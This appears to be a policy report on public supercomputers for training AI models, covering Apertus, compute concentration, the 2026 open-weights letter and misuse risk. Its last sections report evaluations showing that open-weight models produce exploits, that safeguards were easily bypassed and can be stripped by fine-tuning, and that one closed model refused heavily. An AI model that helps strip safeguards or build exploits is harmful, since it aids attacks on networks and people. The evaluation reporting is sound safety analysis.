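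CSCS engineers also contributed to the model itself. The researchers' new activation function, a small calculation that a neural network repeats throughout its layers, did not work with some versions of the software, so the engineers wrote a replacement that did and made it about 20 per cent faster. They also had to deal with outside internet providers whose systems wrongly flagged the project's traffic as an attack, because the team was checking an enormous number of websites to see whether their owners had opted out of AI training. If those providers had blocked CSCS, unrelated scientific projects would have lost access to services they needed.

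The core of the Apertus project took about eight months, during which a storm interrupted the lake-water cooling. A country that bought the same chips without hiring such engineers might get very little from them for a long time. Apertus also depended on Nvidia and HPE to repair their own products, so public ownership of Alps did not make the project independent of private companies.

### What Apertus 1.5 added

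In October 2026 the Swiss team released Apertus 1.5. They continued training the old models, with about 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller one and 2 trillion for the larger. The models can now take in images and audio, handle texts of up to 262,144 tokens (four times as many as before), and reason at length before answering. Xu and colleagues tested the larger model against others with this reasoning mode switched off. The scores below are percentages.

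| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | Olmo 3.1 32B (fully open) | Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 87.6 | 90.5 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 58.5 | 72.1 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 79.6 | 75.0 | 96.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 85.0 | 92.0 |
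| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 90.9 |
| Knowledge in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.9 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 77.7 | 84.7 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 74.2 | 77.8 |

Apertus 1.5 is much better than its predecessor, and it follows instructions nearly as well as the two open-weight models. It is well behind on mathematics, programming and science, even compared with Llama 3.3, which Meta released in December 2024. It also scores lower than both on questions about Switzerland. The smaller Apertus 1.5 does better against models of its own size. It follows instructions better than any of them, including Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight Chinese model, though Qwen is far ahead on mathematics.

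A shortage of chips can't fully explain Apertus's lower scores. The original Apertus run used about six times as much compute as Olmo 3's, yet Olmo 3.1 beats Apertus 1.5 on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Full openness doesn't explain the gap either, since K2-V2, another fully open model with 70 billion parameters, scored 88.1 per cent on general knowledge. Part of the gap probably comes from the Apertus team's decisions to exclude text whose owners had opted out and to spend much of their compute on languages that these tests barely cover. The team also had less experience than the leading laboratories.

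Xu and colleagues are unusually frank about their mistakes. They had to restart the smaller model's training because the learning rate was too high and the launch scripts had left out the best English web text, the mathematics and the code. The data was spread across various people's personal folders, and nobody had a complete list. Later, an automatic clean-up rule on Alps deleted part of the prepared data, and the team had to generate it again.

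Sharing the machine caused other problems. For about two weeks another project needed all of Alps, so the Apertus team could train only at night and on weekends. The larger model's training run then stopped before covering all the image and audio data, because its chips went to the next Apertus campaign. Xu and colleagues think this is one reason why the larger model handles images and sound hardly better than the smaller one does.

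The logged training runs for Apertus 1.5 add up to about 2 million GPU-hours, but CSCS allocated 9 million to the project. The rest went on things like post-training, evaluation, smaller experiments and discarded attempts.

### What France has done with smaller teams

Three years before Apertus, an international research collaboration called BigScience trained BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the run took about three and a half months on 384 of Nvidia's A100 chips in Jean Zay, a supercomputer that the French government pays for. It used 1.08 million GPU-hours. Apertus used about six times as many, on chips with roughly three times the peak speed.

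Jean Zay has since trained several smaller models. *CroissantLLM* (2024) describes a French-English model that took 17 days and about 100,000 GPU-hours to train. Lucie, a model with 7 billion parameters, took 574,564 GPU-hours on newer H100 chips, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). That was roughly 5 per cent of what Jean Zay's H100s can provide in a year.

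Comparing Lucie with Apertus 1.5 also suggests how much good engineering matters. Lucie trained on about 2.3 trillion tokens, which works out at around 1,100 tokens per second per chip. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model is slightly larger than Lucie and used chips of the same generation, but it processed at least 4,900 tokens per second per chip during its main training stages. Lucie's figure may include interruptions that the Apertus figure leaves out, but these are unlikely to explain most of a fourfold difference. If the French team could have matched the Swiss speed, the same allocation would have trained several models like Lucie.

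A much smaller team trained Gaperon, a set of French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025, *GAPERON*). Three doctoral students and four senior researchers at Inria, France's national computing research institute, did the work in 15 months with three large grants of computing time. By the rule of thumb, the largest model took at most about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of what Apertus took.

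Godey and colleagues argue that scarce compute makes academics cautious. Researchers often use a rare large run to repeat and refine methods companies have already tried. This is understandable, since a doctoral student who uses up a grant on an idea that fails may not get another. But it weakens the case for funding such runs, because companies will produce better versions of the same thing.

The Gaperon team selected training text for how well it was written, while other developers often select for educational value. The resulting models scored lower than most comparable models on standard tests, although another language model used as a judge tended to rate their writing higher. The team then deliberately trained a version on the test questions. Its scores became competitive, even on some tests they had left out of the training data, but its writing got moderately worse. They also found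 that common filters for high-quality text rate leaked test questions very highly, so a developer could train on them by accident. A company has little reason to publish such an experiment on its own product.

Apertus also took risks, but its team first tested the changes to the model's design and training method on small models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. In these tests, the changes made training 30 to 40 per cent more efficient. Public programmes could encourage this kind of risk-taking by paying for many cheap trials before a large run, and by accepting that some large runs will disappoint.

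### How far this is from the frontier

Comparisons with the leading companies depend on outside estimates. Epoch AI estimated that Elon Musk's xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, or some 74 times as much as Apertus took. A run of that size would take about seven years on Alps if every GH200 chip worked at the pace of the 90-day estimate. Today's frontier models probably took even more compute to train. If the compute behind leading models has kept doubling every five months, the largest runs of late 2026 would use several hundred times as much as Apertus.

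The difference in money is even larger. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October 2025 that it expected to spend at least $91 billion that year on capital investment, most of it for servers and data centres. At that rate, it spends the £27 million price of the Apertus run every three to four hours. Most of this investment serves customers and will last for years, so it isn't the price of a single model, but no university programme is going to match it. Coles and colleagues note that companies and governments have already announced data centres with around 100,000 GPUs, almost ten times as many as Alps.

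| Training run | Where | Parameters | GPU-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Jean Zay, France | 176 billion | 1.08 million (A100) | – |
| CroissantLLM | Jean Zay, France | 1.3 billion | 0.1 million (A100) | 4.3 × 10²² |
| Lucie | Jean Zay, France | 7 billion | 0.57 million (H100) | about 10²³ |
| Apertus 1.0 | Alps, Switzerland | 70 billion | 6 million (GH200) | 6.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Grok 4 | xAI | undisclosed | undisclosed | about 5 × 10²⁶ |

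Today's public supercomputers are therefore too small for a country to train its own frontier model. Scientists also can't use them to study how abilities develop in models a hundred times larger than Apertus.

Researchers can study training without having the best model. To study memorisation, the Apertus team planted passages from old books in the training data, some once and some as many as 128 times. They trained the model with Goldfish loss, which skips some tokens in each passage so that the model never learns the whole sequence. Afterwards they gave the model the start of a passage and checked whether it could continue word for word. On average it did no better with planted passages than with ones it had never seen.

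Of 10,672 passages, the model closely reproduced only 22, all from famous works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays. These works appear on many websites with small differences in layout. The differences made the method skip different tokens in different copies, so the model eventually saw every token. The experiment needed a new training run, and the result matters for copyright and privacy in models of any size.

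Public models can also serve people whom companies neglect. Romansh, one of Switzerland's four national languages, has only tens of thousands of speakers. Bilingual raters gave the smaller Apertus 1.5 an average of 77 out of 100 for translating German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh. EuroLLM, a European model almost three times its size, scored 3.5, and a model from the French company Mistral scored zero. The raters came from the Apertus team and its professional contacts, but they did not know which model had written each translation.

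However, a government that only wants better support for its languages may not need to train a model from scratch. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes further training of an existing model for Indian languages, which took about 53,000 GPU-hours, not counting tests and discarded runs. That is less than 1 per cent of what Apertus took, but a country that takes this approach depends on whoever made the original model.

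Small models are another realistic aim. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fully open model from the chipmaker AMD that uses only 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token. AMD trained it on 7.1 trillion tokens, which took about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule of thumb, roughly one-fiftieth of the compute used for Apertus. In AMD's own tests, it averaged 73.2 across instruction following, reasoning, mathematics, programming and chat, ahead of small open-weight models from Google and Alibaba. AMD used its own chips, but a run of this size would fit easily on Alps or Jean Zay.

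A run as large as Apertus is harder to justify, because it uses so much computing time that other researchers could use. Its 8.8 million GPU-hours would take up about 9 per cent of a year's capacity on Alps's GH200 chips, but about 70 per cent on Jean Zay's H100s. The same hours would be enough for more than 170 projects the size of the data-mixing study by Baniecki and colleagues. Switzerland could do both kinds of work on one machine. A country with a smaller computer would have to decide whether one national model was worth giving up most of a year of other research.

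## The argument that wider access spreads economic power

Supporters of wider access also argue that a few companies have great influence over which models exist, what they cost and who may use them, because those companies own most of the chips. If more organisations could train models, customers would have more suppliers to choose from, prices would fall, and fewer people would depend on a single company.

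*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) explains why the largest companies' advantage might last. Only very wealthy firms can afford the chips, electricity and engineers they need, or reserve them years ahead. Better models then attract customers, whose payments finance the next data centres. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than 20 times what it spent in all of 2023.

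Control of compute also affects what gets built. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that organisations with the most compute set the agenda for the whole field. In one small example, a team with access to a public supercomputer produced good machine translation into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh.

### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google owned the most, because it designs its own chips. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips. These estimates are based on company disclosures and analysts' figures, and they do not cover every owner.

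Often, one company owns the chips and another trains models on them. The table combines estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with supplier information from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. It gives compute in H100-equivalents, and the true figures could be well above or below those shown. Google DeepMind's, for example, could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

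| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Its parent company, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rents from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Mostly its parent company, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Mostly its own |

Together these developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, a little over a third of Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million. Most AI compute therefore goes to other uses, such as choosing advertisements or serving cloud customers. A newcomer with enough money can rent some of it, but the company renting it out may also be a competitor. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic while its own laboratory, DeepMind, builds competing models.

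Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each stage of the AI supply chain:

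| Stage | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud platforms | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 |

By this measure, the companies that make models face more competition than many of their critics assume. The 71 per cent figure is consistent with this, because five equal shares of 14.2 per cent would add only about 1,000 points. Akimitsu concludes that the public debate focuses on the wrong part of the supply chain.

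That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a market can have a dozen suppliers for everyday tasks and only two or three for the hardest ones, and an index of total use would not show the difference. But the figures do show a limit of public compute programmes. Each new public supercomputer needs memory and packaging from the same few manufacturers, so training more models does not weaken those manufacturers' control over supply.

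### Whether more trainers would lower prices

Cheap open-weight models already compete with closed ones, at least for routine work. *State of AI* (2026) examined 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. Open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen handled large volumes of work at low prices. Customers did not choose on price alone, though. They also made heavy use of more expensive models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and sparing use of a few premium models that cost about $35 per million tokens.

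Large or well-funded companies made most of these cheap models. A university's model can lower prices only if businesses want to use it, and Apertus 1.5 scored below Google's and Meta's open-weight models on most tests. Public compute is more likely to affect prices indirectly, by helping start-ups or training people who later work for competitors.

Low prices can also make it harder to pay for the next model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that open competition drives prices towards marginal cost, the cost of answering one more request, while training remains enormously expensive. Suppose a company spends $20 million on training and publishes the weights. Other companies can then run the model and charge just enough to cover their chips and electricity. If the developer matches their price, it never recovers the $20 million from selling access.

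Customers benefit from published models for as long as somebody keeps paying to train them. Some developers have other reasons to pay, such as selling chips or cloud services, but others may stop publishing. That risk is an economic case for public funding, similar to the one for basic research, where the benefits also go largely to people who did not pay.

### The open letter of July 2026

In July 2026 much of the American technology industry endorsed the competition argument. The Beijing company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. On 24 July Nvidia published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Mistral and Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download.

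Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) points out that the model developers among the letter's first signatories already published weights. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not signed. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), and Amazon signed later. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter listed more than 270 companies and organisations, but not Anthropic.

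The signatories argue that open weights let many organisations build, adapt and sell AI, which creates rivals for model developers and for firms that sell chips, cloud services and applications. Costs then fall, and more people share the gains from AI. Customers can also run a model wherever they like, which makes it harder for a supplier to lock them in. The signatories add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that open models help people defend against cyberattacks.

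They ask policymakers to expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers, to invest in shared data sets, tools and evaluation methods, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They do not specify how much compute they want or who should pay for it.

Anthropic, the most prominent company to stay off the list, replied three days later. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban and accepted much of the economic argument, agreeing that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He disagreed mainly about security.

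Most of the companies in this dispute have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models. It would also like a wider range of customers, because four or five have recently made up about half of its data-centre revenue, and some of the largest chip buyers, including Google and Amazon, now design their own chips. A bank that runs an open model on its own computers is unlikely to design chips. Cloud companies can earn money from hosting whichever model a customer prefers.

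Replit, another signatory, builds its products on other companies' models. Its president, Michele Catasta, says in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) that Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, so that pressure could reduce their profits. Forlini suggests that OpenAI signed partly because it does not want the government to decide which models companies may offer. Amodei writes that protecting American AI companies from competition has never been his goal.

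These interests do not make the signatories' arguments wrong, since open weights could lower prices even if every signatory expected to profit. But the interests may help explain what the letter leaves out. The signatories praise competition in chips but request nothing that would make it easier to replace Nvidia's chips with another company's. More compute for start-ups and researchers, however, would increase sales for several of them.

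### Using a model and being able to make one

The signatories treat open weights and access to compute as parts of the same programme, but only open weights spread the use of existing models, letting organisations build on an advanced model, as they write, "without training one from scratch". Access to compute, together with skilled people, lets more organisations make new models. Those that only use open weights depend on a company to pay for the training and choose to publish the result.

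The Poro models from Finland illustrate both situations. Silo AI, a company in Helsinki, and TurkuNLP, a university research group, pre-trained the first one, Poro 34B, on LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland. For Poro 2, they instead trained Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 further to improve its Finnish. In August 2026, two years after Meta released Llama 3.1, AMD's *Extending Context and Exploring Multilingual Reasoning with Poro 2 Long* (2026) announced a version of Poro 2 that accepts 131,072 tokens at once, 16 times as many as before, and another that reasons about mathematics in Finnish.

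If Meta never released another open model, the Poro team could keep improving the old one, since Meta cannot delete weights that others have downloaded. But the model would fall further behind each year. The team could switch to another developer's open model, quite possibly a Chinese one. The ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, warns that leadership in open models is moving to China as many leading scientists in the United States join closed laboratories. Or the team could pre-train a new model on LUMI, as it did before.

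Few users of open models have that last option. A company that had only ever downloaded Llama would have neither the computer nor the experience to train a model. The Swiss universities could train another model on Alps, and the Allen Institute for AI could train another Olmo, but neither could replace a frontier model.

Public compute may therefore be more useful as insurance than as direct competition. It gives a country some ability to train a decent general-purpose model if companies stop publishing theirs or withdraw access, but only if its engineers stay in practice. A country that waited until then to start training would first have to fix the kinds of faults that the Apertus engineers met on Alps. Regular mid-sized training runs would probably preserve the skills at much lower cost than trying to catch the leading companies every year.

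### Who benefits from public spending

In *Computing Commons*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, Davies and Vipra (2025) warn of value capture, in which private firms take most of the benefit of a public investment. A company might train a model on a public supercomputer and keep all the profit, or turn a university's published research into a product.

Private firms can also benefit before any research begins, because governments have to buy the hardware. Davies and Vipra warn that these purchases can send public money to companies that already dominate the market. Vouchers for commercial cloud services may do the same. Some of their interviewees described governments subsidising deals between large domestic companies that wanted to train models and large foreign chip suppliers. Many governments also rely on hardware companies to teach people how to use the equipment, which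 gives those companies another hold over their customers.

The evidence comes from documents, two roundtables and interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts. It shows how value capture can happen, but not how often it does or how much money is involved. Public purchases on the scale of the American pilot scheme are also too small by the industry's standards to do much to strengthen or weaken Nvidia's position.

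One reply to the objection is public ownership. A government that owns a supercomputer can decide who uses it, and no cloud company can raise the price. Common Wealth, a British think tank, would go further and put AI itself under public ownership, so that the public could decide how it develops. But a publicly owned machine still contains privately made chips. Alps uses Nvidia's, while LUMI-AI, a new machine that the European supercomputing partnership EuroHPC will own, uses AMD's. Buying from AMD at least supports a smaller competitor to Nvidia.

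Public ownership of a computer does not give researchers control over it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* finds that large public computing programmes in the United States and Europe are still far from letting their users govern them.

Governments can also set conditions on what users produce. Davies and Vipra suggest requiring users to publish their findings and share trained models, while allowing commercial use later. Their earlier study, *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024), found that open publication and particular licences were the most common requirements. Governments seldom asked for company shares or a portion of profits, since most programmes support basic research.

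Another reply is to reserve part of the machine for researchers. EuroHPC keeps half its resources for researchers based in the EU and lets member states allocate the rest. This prevents companies from crowding out scientists, but it does not affect what a company does with the results of its own computing time.

### What happened when AMD bought Silo AI

Silo AI is a good test of these replies because it trained models on a public supercomputer and then sold itself to a large company. Silo AI and its university partners trained the Poro and Viking models on the supercomputer, LUMI, which ran on more than 12,000 AMD chips. In July 2024 AMD (2024) announced that it would buy Silo AI for about $665 million in cash.

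The models and LUMI remained public. *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* (2024) links to the weights, training data and code, and lists the training settings, so the sale could not take them away from other users. AMD acquired a company with about 300 AI scientists and engineers, existing customers, and experience of training large models on AMD chips. Some of that experience came from working with engineers at CSC, the Finnish centre that hosts LUMI, to make the software run efficiently. AMD expected the staff's expertise to improve its own products.

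It is hard to say how much public compute contributed to the $665 million price. Silo AI also built AI systems for companies such as Allianz, Philips and Rolls-Royce, and AMD might have bought it for its engineers alone. But an obligation to publish would not have given the public any of the sale price, whereas a 2 per cent shareholding would have been worth about $13 million. Reserving half of LUMI for researchers would have protected their computing time but would not have changed the sale.

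Finland continued to support the company under its new owner. In May 2025 the government's innovation agency awarded AMD Silo AI €15 million for a five-year project whose participants also get dedicated access to LUMI (Business Finland, 2025). The agency argues that the project will create skilled jobs, support exports and keep talented people in Finland. The award is reasonable if the aim is to benefit the Finnish economy, because the engineers can work in Helsinki whoever owns the company. It is harder to defend as a way of spreading economic power, since the money now goes to a subsidiary of a large American chipmaker.

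The effect on competition was mixed. Europe lost an independent company that AMD called the continent's largest private AI laboratory, but Nvidia may now face a stronger rival in chips. A sale to Nvidia would have reduced competition in both markets. AMD has continued to publish Poro models, but if it stopped, Finnish users would have to find another sponsor or another team able to train on LUMI.

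The public would have benefited much less if Silo AI had kept its models secret. Suppose a start-up trains a model on a public machine and promises to publish it within a year, but a cloud company buys the start-up after 11 months. Unless the promise binds the buyer, the cloud company can keep the weights, the engineers and everything they learned. The public computing programme could prevent part of this loss by requiring publication as soon as training ends, but investors would then put less money into a start-up whose main product anyone could download.

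Conditions attached to public computing time are unlikely to keep a start-up independent if its owners want to sell. Reviewing such sales is a job for competition authorities, and it may soon become urgent. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a collapse in the industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Davies and Vipra also want stronger competition policy alongside public compute, including rules that make it easier to switch computing platforms and closer scrutiny of cloud companies that compete with their customers.

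## The argument that wider access makes misuse easier

Public money that lets more organisations train large models may also let more of them train dangerous ones. People who raise this objection worry mostly about attacks on computer systems and help with biological weapons. They expect some of these organisations to misuse their models, publish them, or lose them to thieves, and they point out that nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded. They also argue that the people who protect computer networks or public health will not gain enough from the same models to make up for the harm.

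The number of groups matters because a single release is enough to make a dangerous model available for misuse. Suppose each group able to build such a model has a 5 per cent chance of publishing it in any year. With three groups, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95³, or 14 per cent. With 20 groups, it is 64 per cent. The 5 per cent figure is only illustrative, but because the risk rises with the number of groups, someone might object to a twenty-first laboratory even if its staff are as careful as everyone else's.

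The objection loses force once one group has published the model, because a twenty-first laboratory that could build the same thing then makes little difference. A public compute programme therefore needs to think about marginal risk, the risk that a step adds to what people could already do without it:

marginal risk of an award = risk if the award goes ahead − risk if it does not

Developers can abuse this comparison if each points to the previous release and says that its own model adds little risk. Those small increases may add up to a risk that nobody would have accepted all at once. But a programme decides on one award at a time, and for each one it has to know what a criminal can already download.

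### What anyone can already download

The best measure of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI gave open-weight and closed models the same tests, matched each open-weight model with a closed model that had done about as well, and counted the months between their releases.

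One set of tests had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen were within reach of someone with a technical background but little security experience, eight usually needed an expert with at least ten years' experience, and the other 44 fell in between. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI also built simulated company networks in which a model had to carry out a long attack by itself. On one network, called The Last Ones, the attack takes 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

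| Open-weight model | Similar closed model on the short tasks | Similar closed model on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (DeepSeek, China) | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | None: it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at the time, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

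AISI trusts its results from the short tasks more than those from the networks, because it had many short tasks and only a few networks. The networks were also easier targets than real ones, with no security staff watching and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The study covers only hacking, not biology.

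Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can afford dozens of attempts may not mind using a weaker model.

In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made a large jump in hacking ability. AISI could not say whether open-weight models would match it. Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

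Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a report for Anthropic, conclude that GLM-5.3 can build a complete exploit, a working program that takes advantage of a flaw, without human help. Mythos Preview was the first model to do this at a sophisticated level, and Anthropic shared it only with selected defenders. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced exploits for known bugs in part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On 100 tasks that required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 scored 4 per cent, Mythos Preview 6 per cent and GLM-5.2 zero. These tests suggest that an ability Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release was available to download about four months later.

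Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But Irregular, a security research firm, also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the model completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once and failed every attempt at the other ten. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though the leading models did better.

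The baseline includes refusals as well as ability, because most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by SaferAI, a non-profit. GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks, but it refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

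SaferAI's "none" may depend on which tasks it chose. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, which implies that it blocked some. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

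Closed models have weaknesses too. FAR.AI, another non-profit, found hundreds of ways round the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can fix such weaknesses, screen requests and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this for a copy on somebody else's computer, and the person running that copy can remove the safeguards. Stricter training at Z.ai would probably stop some casual misuse, but not a determined attacker.

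### How falling costs spread a capability

Even if every company stopped publishing weights today, dangerous abilities would still spread, because training gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts that money into arithmetic operations, and f_a converts the operations into p, the performance of the finished model. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the speed of AI chips per dollar doubled about every two years, and that better image-recognition algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost of a given performance by a factor of about 3.6 a year.

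Training costs have fallen at similar rates in other cases. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed to have matched it for a tenth of the price, which would mean the cost fell by a factor of slightly more than three each year.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this progress. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys more performance each year, so the leaders also advance. The table shows both effects for a capability that initially costs $100 million, assuming that costs fall threefold a year.

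| Years later | Cost of the original capability | What $100 million of training would have cost at the original prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $300 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $900 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $2.7 billion |

After three years, a small company or a public programme could afford the original capability. At $2 per GPU-hour, $3.7 million buys about 1.9 million GPU-hours, roughly a fifth of what CSCS allocated to Apertus 1.5. By then, a leader that still spends $100 million has a much better model, and real leaders have increased their budgets every year, which widens their lead.

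Pilz and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the biggest spenders will usually encounter a dangerous ability first. These developers can then warn governments and use their stronger models to prepare defences before others catch up. For instance, they could find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

Stronger models offset the risk from weaker ones only if they can undo the harm that the weaker ones can do. A model that can help design a disease is no less dangerous because a better model exists. Pilz and colleagues concede this for what they call offence-dominant fields, where attack is inherently easier than defence, and name biotechnology as a likely example. Leading developers' advantage also shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling, because smaller developers can then catch up.

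Publishing a model spreads its abilities much faster than falling costs do. If costs fall threefold each year, the $100 million capability would still cost between $53 million and $69 million after four to seven months. If AISI's gap holds, a similar model would be free to download by then. So as long as large companies keep publishing their models, restricting small groups' access to training compute would do little to slow the spread of hacking ability.

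If those companies stopped, the cost of training and a programme's decisions would matter much more. Public compute would then be most useful as insurance, but a publicly funded open model would also add the most risk.

### What an award of computing time adds

An award could contribute to misuse if its holder trained a dangerous model from scratch, fine-tuned an existing open-weight model for a harmful purpose, or published a model that other people misused. The marginal risk differs in each case.

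Training from scratch is least worrying for general-purpose models. A typical university project would get far too few GPU-hours to train a competent hacking assistant. Even Apertus, a much larger project, is weaker at programming than other models anyone can download. A criminal who wanted to break into a hospital's network would do much better to download GLM-5.3 than to submit a research proposal under his own name and wait months for a decision.

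Specialised biology models need separate treatment because they can be very small. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, a DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. They warn that similar tools could help someone develop biological weapons. On today's chips, 10²⁰ FLOP is about 70 GPU-hours, or $140 of rented time. An award of that size hardly makes such a model more likely, since the data and expertise are much harder to get than the money. But a programme can't judge an application's danger by GPU-hours alone.

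Fine-tuning an existing model is the obvious choice for most people with bad intentions. Removing a model's safeguards takes so little compute that a public computing award adds practically nothing for someone who only wants to do that.

However, a larger amount of further training can give a model new abilities, as Z.ai showed when it had GLM-5.3 practise hacking. The extra reinforcement learning that improved Olmo 3 after its first release took about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000 at $2 an hour. Most academics could never pay that, but a national programme could award it fairly easily. If a research group used it to teach the best open-weight model to find software flaws, the result might be better at that task than any other model available to download. Such a project is probably the way an award could add most to the risk of hacking. But refusing every project of this kind could deprive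 people who repair software of a very useful tool.

Some risk comes from people who mean no harm. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, cites research showing that ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety training and that standard tests often miss the change. A programme that pays for hundreds of fine-tuning projects will almost certainly produce some models like this. Little protection is lost if the original model's refusals were as weak as GLM-5.2's, but when a developer has worked hard on a model's safeguards, a group that publishes an altered version should test them again.

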